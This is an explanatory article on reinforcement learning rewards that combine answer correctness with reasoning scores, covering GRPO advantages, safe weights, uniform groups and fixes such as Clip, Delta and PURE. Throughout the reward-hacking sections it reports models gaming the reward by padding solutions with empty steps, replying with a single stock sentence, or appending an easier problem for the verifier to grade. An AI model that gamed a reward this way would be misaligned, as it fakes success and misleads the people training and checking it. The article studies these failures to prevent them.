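# Rewards that combine answer correctness with measures of reasoning contribution in training language models

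## How a reward can score both the answer and the reasoning

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, a rule gives the attempt a score called the reward, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. AI developers use it to improve the reasoning of language models. The model writes a chain of thought, which is its working before the final answer, and the reward usually depends only on whether that answer is correct. A combined reward adds a second score, which may measure how good the reasoning is or how much it contributed to getting the answer right.

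Researchers have tried many such scores since 2024, mostly on small open models of roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters and mostly on mathematics problems. In every case, the designer must first decide how to combine two numbers so that the sum still rewards what they wanted.

### From rollouts to updates

Training starts from a question with a known answer. The model answers it several times, choosing words with some randomness, and each complete response is called a rollout. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) used 64 rollouts per question; *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives 8 or 16 as the conventional choice. A checker, usually a short program, then compares each final answer with the known answer. The result is the outcome reward. In its simplest form, used in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), the reward is 1 if the response contains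 the correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

A reward of 1 means little by itself, since on an easy question nearly every rollout earns it. Training therefore works with the advantage, which is how much better a rollout scored than the others for the same question. *DeepSeekMath* introduced the method that most later work builds on, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It computes the advantage of rollout i as

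A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

where R_i is that rollout's reward, and the mean and standard deviation run over the group of rollouts for one question. If two of four rollouts are right, the mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the advantages are +1 for the right answers and −1 for the wrong ones. The update then raises the probability of the text in rollouts with positive advantages and lowers it in the rest, more strongly the larger the advantage.

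With an outcome reward, every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout gets the same advantage. Suppose a thirty-step solution contains an error at step 12 and another at step 20 that cancels it. The answer is correct, so both errors get +1, as does every other step. If a solution has twenty-nine good steps and one error that makes the answer wrong, every step gets −1. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, attribute this difficulty, known as the credit assignment problem, to sparse rewards, because a response that may be thousands of tokens long gets only one number at the end.

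There is a reasonable case for rewarding only the final answer. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove that this favours correct reasoning on average, provided that sound chains of thought reach the right answer more often than flawed ones and that the groups of sampled responses are large and contain both right and wrong answers. Suppose half of a model's chains are sound, and that sound chains reach the right answer 90% of the time and flawed ones 30%. The average advantage is then about +0.61 for a sound chain and −0.61 for a flawed one. But the flawed chains that reach the right answer each get an advantage of +0.82, the same as sound chains that do. The push toward sound reasoning also weakens as the two success rates get closer, so it is very weak on questions where a guess or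 a shortcut works nearly as well as a proper derivation.

### What the second score can measure

Reasoning scores fall into four broad kinds. The first is step quality, or whether each step is correct, often judged by a process reward model, a model trained to score each step of a solution. The second is the change in the chance of success, which compares how often the model finishes correctly when it continues from just after a step with how often it does so from just before. The third is the change in the answer's likelihood, which compares the probability the model assigns to the correct answer with and without the reasoning. The fourth is the answer's dependence on the reasoning, which measures whether the answer changes when someone removes or alters the written working. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) calls this property causal importance.

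A reasoning step's local correctness can differ from its contribution to the final answer. A true but irrelevant remark contributes nothing, while a false start may contribute a good deal if it leads the model to notice the right method. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the labels used to train process reward models already mix these two meanings. "Contribution measure" is the general term for scores of how reasoning helps or determines the answer, and strictly it does not cover step quality in the sense of local correctness.

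### Adding and gating

Write c for correctness (1 or 0), q for the reasoning score, and w for the weight on that score. The additive form is

R = c + wq

and it pays for reasoning whatever the answer. The gated form is

R = c(1 + wq)

where multiplication by c acts as the gate: a wrong answer earns zero however well its reasoning scores.

As an example, a model generates four rollouts, A to D, for one question. Rollouts A and B answer correctly, while C and D do not. Their reasoning scores are 0.2, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, respectively. The table gives each rollout's reward, with its GRPO advantage in brackets.

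| Rollout | c | q | Outcome only | Additive, w = 0.5 | Additive, w = 2 | Gated, w = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0.2 | 1 (+1.00) | 1.10 (+0.62) | 1.40 (−0.16) | 1.40 (+0.30) |
| B | 1 | 0.9 | 1 (+1.00) | 1.45 (+1.26) | 2.80 (+1.34) | 2.80 (+1.51) |
| C | 0 | 0.9 | 0 (−1.00) | 0.45 (−0.57) | 1.80 (+0.27) | 0 (−0.90) |
| D | 0 | 0.1 | 0 (−1.00) | 0.05 (−1.31) | 0.20 (−1.45) | 0 (−0.90) |

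At w = 0.5, the additive reward works as intended. Both right answers score higher than both wrong ones, and B, which has better reasoning than A, gets about twice A's advantage. At w = 2, the wrong answer C gets a reward of 1.8, while the right answer A gets only 1.4. C's advantage is now positive and A's is negative, so the update makes C more likely and A less likely.

The safe range for w follows in two lines. The least that a right answer can earn is 1 + w·q_min, and the most that a wrong answer can earn is w·q_max. Every right answer outranks every wrong one if 1 + w·q_min > w·q_max, which rearranges to

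w(q_max − q_min) < 1

In words, the weight times the range of the reasoning score must stay below the reward gap between right and wrong. For a score between 0 and 1, any weight below 1 is safe for every possible group. (In the group above the reversal comes only at about w = 1.43, because the two rollouts that change places, A and C, are 0.7 apart.)

Published designs apply this rule in different ways. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, train software agents whose patches pass or fail a test suite, and add a score between −1 and 1, weighted by a0 for failures and a1 for passes. They require a0 + a1 < 1, which is the same inequality, since a failure can earn at most a0 and a pass at least 1 − a1. Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, leave a much wider margin, because their answer reward is +1 or −1 and their extra term moves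 it by at most 0.05. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) avoids weights by ranking responses. It puts all correct responses ahead of all incorrect ones, sorts the correct ones by length in coarse bins, and uses a reward model only to order responses within a bin.

A gate removes the need for the inequality as long as q is never negative, so designers can set the reasoning term very high. *StructReward* (2026), which trains models to reason about images and text, gives 0.25 for a correct answer and, only if the answer is correct, up to 0.86 more for reasoning steps that match a reference.

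However, ranking correct responses above wrong ones does not ensure that training reinforces every correct response. In the gated form with w = 10, A receives a reward of 3, B receives 10, and the group mean is 3.25. A still ranks above both wrong answers, but its advantage is negative, so training discourages a correct response because a better-reasoned one in the same group raised the mean. Whether that is desirable depends on how much one trusts q.

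### When every rollout has the same outcome

If all the rollouts in a group are right, or all are wrong, the outcome reward is constant, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update. Adding a reasoning score changes that, and by more than the size of w would suggest. When all are right, R_i = 1 + w·q_i. The mean is 1 + w·mean(q), the standard deviation is w·std(q), and so

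A_i = w(q_i − mean(q)) / (w·std(q)) = (q_i − mean(q)) / std(q)

The weight has cancelled. Exactly the same happens in an all-wrong group under the additive form, where R_i = w·q_i.

If the four rollouts above had all been right, with the same reasoning scores as before, their advantages would be −0.86, +1.00, +1.00 and −1.13, whether w were 0.5 or 0.001. D, though correct, would have a more negative advantage than a wrong answer has in the outcome-only column of the table. Gwak and Ritter derive this result for their own reward. They also account for the tiny constant (10⁻⁶ in their case) that real implementations add to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. Because of this constant, the weight matters again once w·std(q) is about that small, but in practice no one sets the weight so low.

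Standardizing cancels the size of the score differences as well as the weight. *CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of eight correct responses, one of which scores lower than the rest on a secondary reward. That response gets a standardized score of −2.47 whether it trails by 0.5 or 0.01. Scorer noise that would have a negligible effect in a group with both correct and incorrect responses can therefore determine the whole update in a uniform group.

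Such groups are common. If the model solves a question with probability p, a group of G rollouts is uniform (all correct or all wrong) with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. With G = 8, this probability is under 1% for a question the model gets right half the time, but 66% for one it gets right 95% of the time. Bay and Yearick applied the calculation to 215,608 mathematics problems with measured solve rates and found that 44% of groups of eight would be uniform. The share of all-correct groups should grow during training, as the model improves on the questions it practises.

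Leng and colleagues provide some evidence that this does harm. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on a mixture of mathematics, code, instruction following and writing, with a gated bonus for short responses. Late in training, every response was correct in 16% of the mathematics groups used for the update, so only the length bonus distinguished the responses in those groups. Removing the gated bonuses raised mathematics scores by 7.9 points but lowered writing scores by 5.3 points, so the secondary rewards had some benefit. Because the bonus measured length rather than reasoning, and the run normalized each reward separately, the result is evidence about the mechanism and only indirectly about reasoning scores.

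The two forms differ when every answer in a group is wrong. Under the gated form, every rollout receives zero reward and there is no update. Under the additive form, the reasoning score alone determines the update, at full strength, with no correct answer to check it against. Wu and colleagues see this as an opportunity because failed attempts at repairing software differ greatly, and an agent that found the relevant file came closer than one that did not. Their main experiments apply the extra score only to failures, with a weight of 0.15. The model compares its own failed attempts in pairs, with access to a reference solution. Compared with training on test results alone, this raised the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, from 32.1% to 34.7%. Random scores of the same size did not reproduce the gain. An additive term can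 therefore help a model learn from failed attempts when its scorer is informative. A gate gives up that benefit but never reinforces a wrong answer because of a high q, and experiments that vary the gate offer evidence on which approach is better.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposed Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the division by the standard deviation. It did so for a different reason, because the division gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Dropping the division also makes the size of w matter in uniform groups. The advantage there becomes w(q_i − mean(q)), so cutting w by a factor of ten cuts the advantage by the same factor. In mixed groups, w matters with or without the division, though with the division its influence depends on how many rollouts were right.

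Other remedies keep the division by the standard deviation. Bay and Yearick describe how another variant, DAPO, discards groups whose rewards have zero standard deviation. An additive score makes that standard deviation nonzero, so the filter has to use correctness alone. Leng and colleagues make the secondary scores equal among responses that already have full marks on the main task, so those scores have no effect in groups where every answer is right. *GDPO* (2026) normalizes each reward separately and then adds the results, which keeps the weight in the sum but still scales small differences in q up to a standard size. Some designers want the reasoning score to dominate once a question has become easy. *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025) multiplies its process reward for correct solutions by the group's accuracy, so that the reward is largest when every answer is right.

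A bonus can also cancel out under GRPO. If all correct rollouts in a group receive the same extra factor, so that R_i = (1 + C)c_i, the factor multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the advantage and cancels, leaving the same advantages as the plain outcome reward. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this problem for bonuses computed once per question. A reasoning score must differ between rollouts for the same question to have an effect.

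### Reward hacking and how to detect it

Reward hacking means raising the reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. In a combined reward, this usually happens through q, the reasoning score. A checker with a reference answer is hard to pass with a wrong answer, but q is an estimate, and training pushes the model toward text on which that estimate is too high. Liu and colleagues warn that process reward models can be severely hacked in this kind of training. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of failed and repaired training runs, mentions a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

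The basic test of a combined reward is whether accuracy on held-out questions rises with it. A rising training reward is not enough evidence, because the increase can come entirely from wq. Even if both rise, the reasoning term may not be the cause, since accuracy usually improves under a plain outcome reward too. A convincing experiment therefore also needs a run without the reasoning term, and preferably one with random numbers in its place, because any variation in that term will produce updates in uniform groups.

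Gwak and Ritter ran two controls on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, one with no reasoning term and one with random scores, treating the most common answer among the rollouts as correct. Average accuracy on four mathematics and science benchmarks was 25.5% without a reasoning term, 26.0% with random scores, and 27.6% with a score that favours a particular pattern of uncertainty over the course of a response. The 95% interval for the difference between that score and random scores runs from −0.06 to 2.54 points. On a separate test of spotting errors in other solutions, the models trained with random scores and with the uncertainty-based score both reached 68.0%.

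A reward meant to make answers depend on the written reasoning could succeed without changing held-out accuracy, so it also needs a separate measure of that dependence. But a judgement of reasoning quality cannot replace the accuracy test. Gwak and Ritter selected correct solutions using two scores, one based on the model's confidence and one on the pattern of its uncertainty, and had a separate model grade them. The confidence score picked better-graded solutions than random selection did, and the uncertainty-pattern score picked worse-graded ones. Yet when they fine-tuned the model on correct solutions weighted by each score, the uncertainty-pattern score gave higher accuracy, 29.5% against 28.1%.

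## Adding step scores to correctness, and how models padded their solutions

The most direct combined reward sums a score for each step of a solution and adds a bonus for a correct answer. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried this in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, using process reward models, which had already worked well for picking the best of several finished solutions. But training with the step scores reduced a small model's accuracy to less than half its starting level.

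### How a process reward model learns to score steps

A process reward model reads a question and a solution up to the end of some step, and outputs a score r for that step, here between 0 and 1. It learns from partial solutions that carry a label y, which is 1 for a good step and 0 for a bad one. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss

−[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

which is near zero when the score agrees with the label and grows without limit as the score approaches the wrong extreme.

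The step labels take the most effort to produce. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, note that PRM800K, the most widely used set of human labels, needed 800,000 step judgements to cover only 12,000 problems. Gao and colleagues used an automatic method instead. They sampled 16 solutions per question from Qwen2-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and kept the questions that had both right and wrong solutions. They then cut each solution after every step and had the same model finish it eight times from that point. They labelled a step 1 if any of the eight completions reached the known answer. For ten-step solutions, this required 1,280 completions per question.

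This label records whether the problem is still solvable after the step, which is different from whether the step helped. If the completing model succeeds after a step with probability p, the step counts as good with probability 1 − (1 − p)^8, which is 57% at p = 0.1 and 90% at p = 0.25. An empty step such as "Step done." barely changes p, so after a sound beginning it would usually count as good too. The labels therefore do little to teach the scorer that a useless step is bad.

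Other labelling methods share this weakness. Rahman and colleagues label steps without using known answers. A 32-billion-parameter model checks each step 16 times, and the majority verdict becomes the label. On 788 steps that the researchers labelled themselves, the majority verdict matched their labels 89% of the time, compared with 76% for a single check. But the model checks only whether a step is correct, so a true remark that doesn't help solve the problem still passes.

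### Why the sum went wrong

With c for correctness and r_1 to r_K for the scores of a solution's K steps, Gao and colleagues' reward is

R = 5c + w(r_1 + r_2 + … + r_K), with w = 1

The full objective also subtracts a penalty for drifting from the original model. The rule for safe weights requires the reasoning term to vary by less than the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers, which is 5 here. A sum of K step scores can reach K, so the rule holds only if every solution has fewer than five steps.

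The training algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which is older than GRPO and gives each token its own advantage. The advantage is the total reward from that token onward, called the return, minus a second network's prediction of it. Each step therefore gets credit for the scores of all the steps after it.

Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct and tested it on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Before this training, the model solved 24.9% of the problems with greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next token. Training on correctness alone raised accuracy to 30.6%. Adding a learned estimate of whether the final answer was right left accuracy at 30.6%, and the researchers suggest this was probably because the reward already included an exact check of the answer. Adding the step scores lowered accuracy to 11.2% after one pass through the training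 data, and it fell further in later passes. Standardizing the step scores only delayed the decline, with accuracy at 29.7% after two passes and 12.4% after five.

In one solution from the failed run, the problem was to find the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, and so on. The model's first steps were "Understand pattern.", "Find known numbers." and "Establish formula.", which scored 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96 although they contained no mathematics. Later steps shrank to single words and an emoji. The solution's total return was 146.42. Since each step can score at most 1 and a right answer adds at most 5, the solution must have had more than 140 steps.

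The scorer gave "Step nothing." a low score of 0.13. Because step scores are summed, though, any extra step with a positive score increases the return, while stopping adds zero. A more accurate scorer would make the return grow more slowly, but padding would still increase it.

Gao and colleagues confirmed this by padding solutions themselves. In one example, they took a correct solution to a problem about dividing up baseball cards and made versions that added lines such as "Step done." and "Step end." at the end, repeated a middle step, or repeated the last sentence. Under the summed reward, the versions with nonsense steps or a repeated middle step scored far above the original. A constant penalty per step did not prevent this. With either that penalty or another common remedy, dividing the scores by the number of steps, the version that repeated its last sentence often enough also scored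 above the original.

### Two repairs, Clip and Delta

The first repair, Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each score and caps the result at zero:

clipped score = min(r_k − η, 0)

A step that scores above the threshold adds nothing to the total reward, and a step that scores below it subtracts the difference, so adding steps can never raise the total.

The second, Delta, rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's, r_k − r_(k+1). The second-to-last step receives its full score, and the last step receives nothing because the correctness reward already covers it. Potential-based shaping, an older technique, also uses differences, but with the opposite sign, so it rewards a rise in the score. Although Delta rewards a fall, its rewards add up to r_1, because every score after the first is added once and subtracted once.

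Suppose a correct four-step solution has scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9, which sum to 3.2. Appending ten filler steps that score 0.7 each adds 7 to that sum. In this example, η is 0.8.

- Under Clip, the four steps earn 0, 0, −0.2 and 0. Each filler step earns −0.1, so the ten together cost 1.
- Under Delta, the four steps earn 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0, which makes 0.9. In the longer version, the first four earn 0.1, 0.2, −0.3 and 0.2, the next eight earn 0, the thirteenth earns 0.7 and the last earns 0. The total is again 0.9.

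The table adds the 5 points for the right answer.

| Step reward | Four steps | Four steps and ten fillers | Effect of the filler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain sum | 8.2 | 15.2 | +7.0 |
| Clip | 4.8 | 3.8 | −1.0 |
| Delta | 5.9 | 5.9 | 0 |
| Clip, then Delta | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |

Under the plain sum, the padded solution would earn 10.2 even with a wrong answer, more than the short correct one. Clip and Delta both prevent that here. Clip limits how high the return can go but not how low. With fifty filler steps instead of ten, the correct solution would earn −0.2, less than a wrong one whose steps all clear the threshold. Clip also subtracts 0.2 for the genuine third step, so it slightly favours leaving out steps that score below the threshold. Delta keeps the total between 0 and 1 plus the correctness reward, however long the solution gets.

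Delta can still slightly reward filler, because PPO evaluates each token by the return from that token onward. Gao and colleagues prove that from any step but the last, this return equals the step's own score plus correctness. After step four of the example, stopping therefore yields 5, while starting a filler step yields 5.7. Clipping the scores first removes this incentive by lowering the filler step's return to 4.9. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Delta alone trained stably and reached 30.7%, Clip alone reached 30.3%, and both together reached 31.4%.

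### What the repaired scores added

Gao and colleagues then trained six models with the combined reward and compared the results with training on correctness alone. Each cell gives accuracy on MATH in percent, first with greedy decoding and then with random sampling at temperature 1.

| Model | Untrained | Correctness only | With clipped Delta scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 24.90 / 16.79 | 30.58 / 27.05 | 31.44 / 28.20 |
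| Qwen2-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 69.98 / 64.51 | 70.26 / 66.29 | 70.94 / 68.13 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 76.00 / 72.05 | 76.34 / 74.22 | 76.78 / 74.63 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 57.54 / 48.27 | 60.14 / 56.39 | 60.54 / 58.17 |
| Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct | 75.30 / 72.09 | 76.42 / 73.12 | 76.00 / 74.09 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 83.30 / 52.76 | 83.16 / 79.95 | 83.38 / 81.22 |

Most of the large gains over the untrained models come from the correctness reward. For example, correctness alone produces nearly all of the 28-point gain in the last row, which also partly reflects the untrained model's tendency to produce strange characters under random sampling. Adding step scores changed greedy accuracy by between −0.42 and +0.86 points, with an average of +0.36. MATH has 5,000 test problems, so each accuracy figure has a standard error of 0.5 to 0.7 points, and no single greedy difference is strong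 evidence of an effect. Random sampling gives better evidence, since accuracy rose for all six models, by 1.24 points on average. The chance of finding at least one right answer in 16 attempts changed by less than half a point for every model, which suggests that the step scores made the models somewhat more reliable on problems they could already solve.

### DeepSeek's reasons for rewarding only the outcome

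Three months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. DeepSeek trained the first version, R1-Zero, with rule-based rewards for correct answers and for putting the reasoning between the required tags. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a math competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

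They give three reasons against step scores. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling does not scale. Finally, they write that a learned scorer "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that retraining it takes extra computing resources and complicates the whole process. They still found such scorers good at reranking finished answers and guiding a search, but judged the benefit in large-scale training too small to justify the extra computing. A survey by Liu and colleagues similarly reports that process reward models often do better than whole-answer scorers at selecting solutions but have no clear advantage in reinforcement learning.

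The DeepSeek developers published no measurements of their attempt and say their failures do not prove the approach unworkable. Gao and colleagues' results support the warning about hacking but weaken the claim that it happens "inevitably", because changing the reward calculation stopped the padding without retraining the scorer. DeepSeek's objection to the amount of computation is better supported, since labelling every step with eight completions takes a lot of computation for a gain of about one point of accuracy.

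### Longer and shorter solutions in later work

In later experiments, models either padded their solutions or shortened them to almost nothing, depending largely on how the number of steps affected the reward.

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using the sum of step scores as a reward, and training collapsed after 25 iterations. By iteration 80, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. A correctness reward on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse. The scorer gave negative scores to wrong steps and higher scores to planning than to calculation, so the model learned to write plans without carrying them out.

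Averaging step scores still rewards padding, even though an average can't grow without limit as a sum can. If one of five steps is wrong, the share of correct steps is 0.8. Splitting the four correct steps into nineteen raises the share to 0.95 without fixing the error. Rahman and colleagues saw this happen when their reward gave 40% weight to the share of correct steps and 60% to a trained verifier's overall verdict. One problem took the model 19 steps after 80 iterations and 39 steps by iteration 270, with simple additions spread over several lines. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) describes the same pattern when the average step score is added to a real correctness check. Responses became long and repetitive, and accuracy fell below that of training on correctness alone.

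Accuracy can collapse late in training, so a run that is stopped early may look successful. *PAPO* (2026) describes a run in which accuracy rose normally to 44.0% over the first 300 iterations. Responses then lengthened rapidly because the scorer gave verbose ones higher scores. After iteration 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 iterations while the reward reached its maximum.

Agents that act over many turns can pad with actions as well as words. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) covers models that edit video with software tools. With a fixed weight on the step scores, 44.1% of rollouts hit the limit before delivering a result, against 0.3% with the outcome reward alone. Reducing the weight during training largely fixed this. The average score on three types of task was then 0.568, against 0.559 with the outcome reward alone. On a fourth type, the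 model improved on the untrained model by 0.141, against 0.050 with the outcome reward alone, so the early step scores seem to have helped there.

Solutions shrink when extra steps lower the reward, or when attempting nothing is the safest way to avoid a bad score. Rahman and colleagues tested an existing method that divides each step's reward by the number of steps, and the model packed whole solutions into a single step. Cheng and colleagues got the same result from a baseline that penalised responses with more steps. They also saw replies of "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. Their scorer reads from left to right, so the score it gives an opening can't depend on whether a solution follows.

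Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on step scores with no correctness term. With one scorer, built to find the first wrong step, the model came to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no error, so the model earned a perfect reward at 0% accuracy. With another scorer, which estimates the chance of success, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4%. To measure how much style affected this second scorer, the researchers reworded the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.64 to 0.47. The untrained model averaged 0.25, so about 43% of the gain came from style. The training problems were from AIME and far too hard for a model of this size, so the low accuracy is less informative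 than the high reward.

Adding a correctness term to the reward helps keep responses from shrinking, because an empty reply cannot contain the right answer. In *TRACE* (2026), a model trained only on a score for argument structure reduced its reasoning to one claim with minimal evidence. When length was also controlled, it wrote well-organised but irrelevant text, and the problem eased only when accuracy was added to the reward. Padding is harder to catch with a correctness term, because a padded solution can still end in the right answer. In one of Cheng and colleagues' runs, long repetitive responses began to pass the answer check at iteration 361, and training had collapsed by iteration 365.

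There is also evidence that checking steps can help even when the reward does not include separate step scores. Rahman and colleagues used a verifier that checked each step of a solution, then gave a single yes or no as the whole reward. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on known answers. The verifier had 14 billion parameters and was trained on judgements from a 32-billion-parameter model, so some of the gain may come from knowledge transferred from the larger models. The method also needed strict format rules. Without them, the model appended an unrelated problem that it could solve, and the verifier graded that one instead.

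*Beyond Correctness* removes the step scores from the reward and uses them only to filter training rollouts. This gave higher accuracy than rewarding correctness alone and prevented runaway growth in solution length. Cheng and colleagues kept the step scores in the reward but replaced their sum with their minimum, so a solution scores only as high as its weakest step.

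## Paying for the weakest step, with a temperature

Cheng and colleagues named this use of the minimum PURE, for Process-sUpervised Reinforcement lEarning. A temperature controls how strictly the minimum applies.

PURE takes the minimum from a method researchers use to choose among finished solutions. They score each candidate by its lowest-scoring step and pick the candidate with the highest score. This suits mathematics, where one false step invalidates a derivation however good the others are. Some researchers multiply the step scores instead. In a blog post on PURE, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) reject the product because it shrinks toward zero in long solutions and cannot handle negative scores, which their scorer gives to wrong steps.

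The minimum step score has no clear advantage for choosing among finished solutions. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) reports slightly better results with the average, though it keeps the minimum on the principle that a single error makes a proof invalid. Training is different because the model can change what it writes. It can raise the average by adding easy steps, but it can raise the minimum only by improving or omitting the worst step.

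### How the minimum changes each step's credit

In PURE, a step's return is no longer the sum of the rewards from that step onward. If the worst of n steps is number m, the return of step t is

G_t = min(r_t, …, r_n) if t ≤ m, and 0 if t > m

Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score, because the earlier steps led the model to it. Later steps get nothing, because they cannot change the minimum score.

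Cheng and colleagues approximate this rule by rescaling the scores before the usual summing:

r_i* = r_i · exp(−r_i/T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j/T)

The factor multiplying r_i is a softmax over the negatives of the scores. It gives each step a share between 0 and 1, the shares add up to 1, and the step with the lowest score gets the largest share. The temperature T sets how unequal the shares are. If one step's score is lower than another's by T, its share is e (about 2.7) times as large. The rest of the training code stays the same.

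If a solution's three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and −0.6, their shares at T = 1 are about 0.15, 0.17 and 0.68. Multiplying each score by its share gives rescaled scores of 0.14, 0.13 and −0.41, which add up to −0.14. At T = 0.1, the third step's share is almost 1 and the total is −0.60. The table gives the return of each step. The return of step 1 is also the solution's total, and the last column shows that total after the model adds ten filler steps scoring 0.9 each.

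| Method | Step 1 (total) | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total with ten fillers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain sum | 1.10 | 0.20 | −0.60 | 10.10 |
| Very high T | 0.37 | 0.07 | −0.20 | 0.78 |
| T = 1 | −0.14 | −0.27 | −0.41 | 0.49 |
| T = 0.1 | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.60 |

As T rises, the shares become equal and the total approaches the average score, which filler can still raise. Even at T = 1, ten filler steps turn a negative total into a positive one. As T falls toward zero, the total approaches the minimum score, so filler stops raising it, but the other steps' scores also stop affecting it. A solution with one bad step then gets the same total as one whose steps are all equally bad, and a single misjudged step can determine the whole reward.

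In *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026) compared the two extremes, rewarding the minimum step score and rewarding the average. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on multiple-choice medical questions without using known answers. With the minimum, accuracy rose by 8.5 points. With the average, accuracy ended 0.9 points below where it started, while the reward approached its maximum of 1.

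A low temperature also penalises sound steps that come before an error. Cheng and colleagues illustrate their method with a nine-step solution from training, in which the first three steps are planning and the fifth is the first wrong one. Under the plain sum, the first planning step has a return of 2.54 and the first wrong step −1.07, so the model learns to plan and not to solve. With the rescaled scores at T = 1, those returns are −0.14 and −0.32. Every step loses, and the first wrong step loses most. But the actual training runs used T = 0.1, at which the same scores give each of the first five steps about −0.66. (These figures leave out the baseline, an average over the other rollouts that the algorithm subtracts.)

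This may waste useful work. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,000 wrong responses and found that 88% had at least one correct step before the first error. On eight of 30 problems from AIME 2025, the model failed all 32 attempts but found the right answer at least once when it continued from the correct opening of a failed attempt. The comparison favors the openings, since each problem could supply up to 32 of them and the model continued each one 32 times.

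*Save the Good Prefix* uses the step scorer only to locate the first error. In a wrong response, the text before the error gets a partial reward between 0 and 1, and the text after it gets none. The paper reports higher accuracy than training on correctness alone and than two earlier methods that use step scores. Both earlier methods give the whole response a single reward, so the comparison does not show whether the new method beats PURE.

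### Results with and without checked answers

Cheng and colleagues trained their scorer, which has 7 billion parameters, on the human labels in PRM800K. They then trained each of three models in three ways, using about 8,000 problems from MATH and eight rollouts per problem. The first way used only the outcome reward, with known answers for every problem. The second used only step scores. The third used step scores on every problem and added the outcome reward on a random tenth of them, about 800. The table gives average accuracy in percent on five mathematics benchmarks.

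| Model | Untrained | Correctness only | Step scores only | Step scores and 10% checked answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Training on step scores alone roughly matched training on correctness alone, without using known answers for the training problems. Runs with step scores also reached the same accuracy on a 500-problem subset of MATH in about 30% of the iterations. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had collapsed at iteration 25 with summed scores, but it stayed stable for more than 200 iterations in both versions that used the minimum.

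The best result, 53.3%, depends heavily on AMC23, a benchmark with 40 problems. The mixed run scored 82.5% on it and the other two runs scored 60.0%, a difference of nine problems. On the other four benchmarks, the mixed run averaged 46.0%, against 45.4% for step scores alone and 45.3% for correctness alone. On the other two models, the gains from mixing were spread more evenly across benchmarks. All the figures come from the best checkpoint saved during training, so the step-score results predate any later collapse.

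The mixed reward adds the two terms with equal weight and no gate. The rule for safe weights requires the weakest-step score to vary by less than 1, the gap between right and wrong answers. In the nine-step example, individual step scores ranged from −0.70 to 0.99. A correct solution whose weakest step scored −0.7 would receive a reward of about 0.3, less than a wrong solution whose weakest step scored 0.5.

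Cheng and colleagues varied the temperature in a shorter comparison of 230 iterations on Qwen2.5-7B with the mixed reward. Average accuracy was 42.8% at T = 0.01, 45.6% at T = 0.1 and 42.8% at T = 1. This only weakly supports 0.1, because accuracy at 0.01 and 0.1 was identical on two of the five benchmarks and differed by just two problems on each of two others. All five scores for T = 0.1 also match those in the main results for step scores alone, so the T = 0.1 row may come from a different run.

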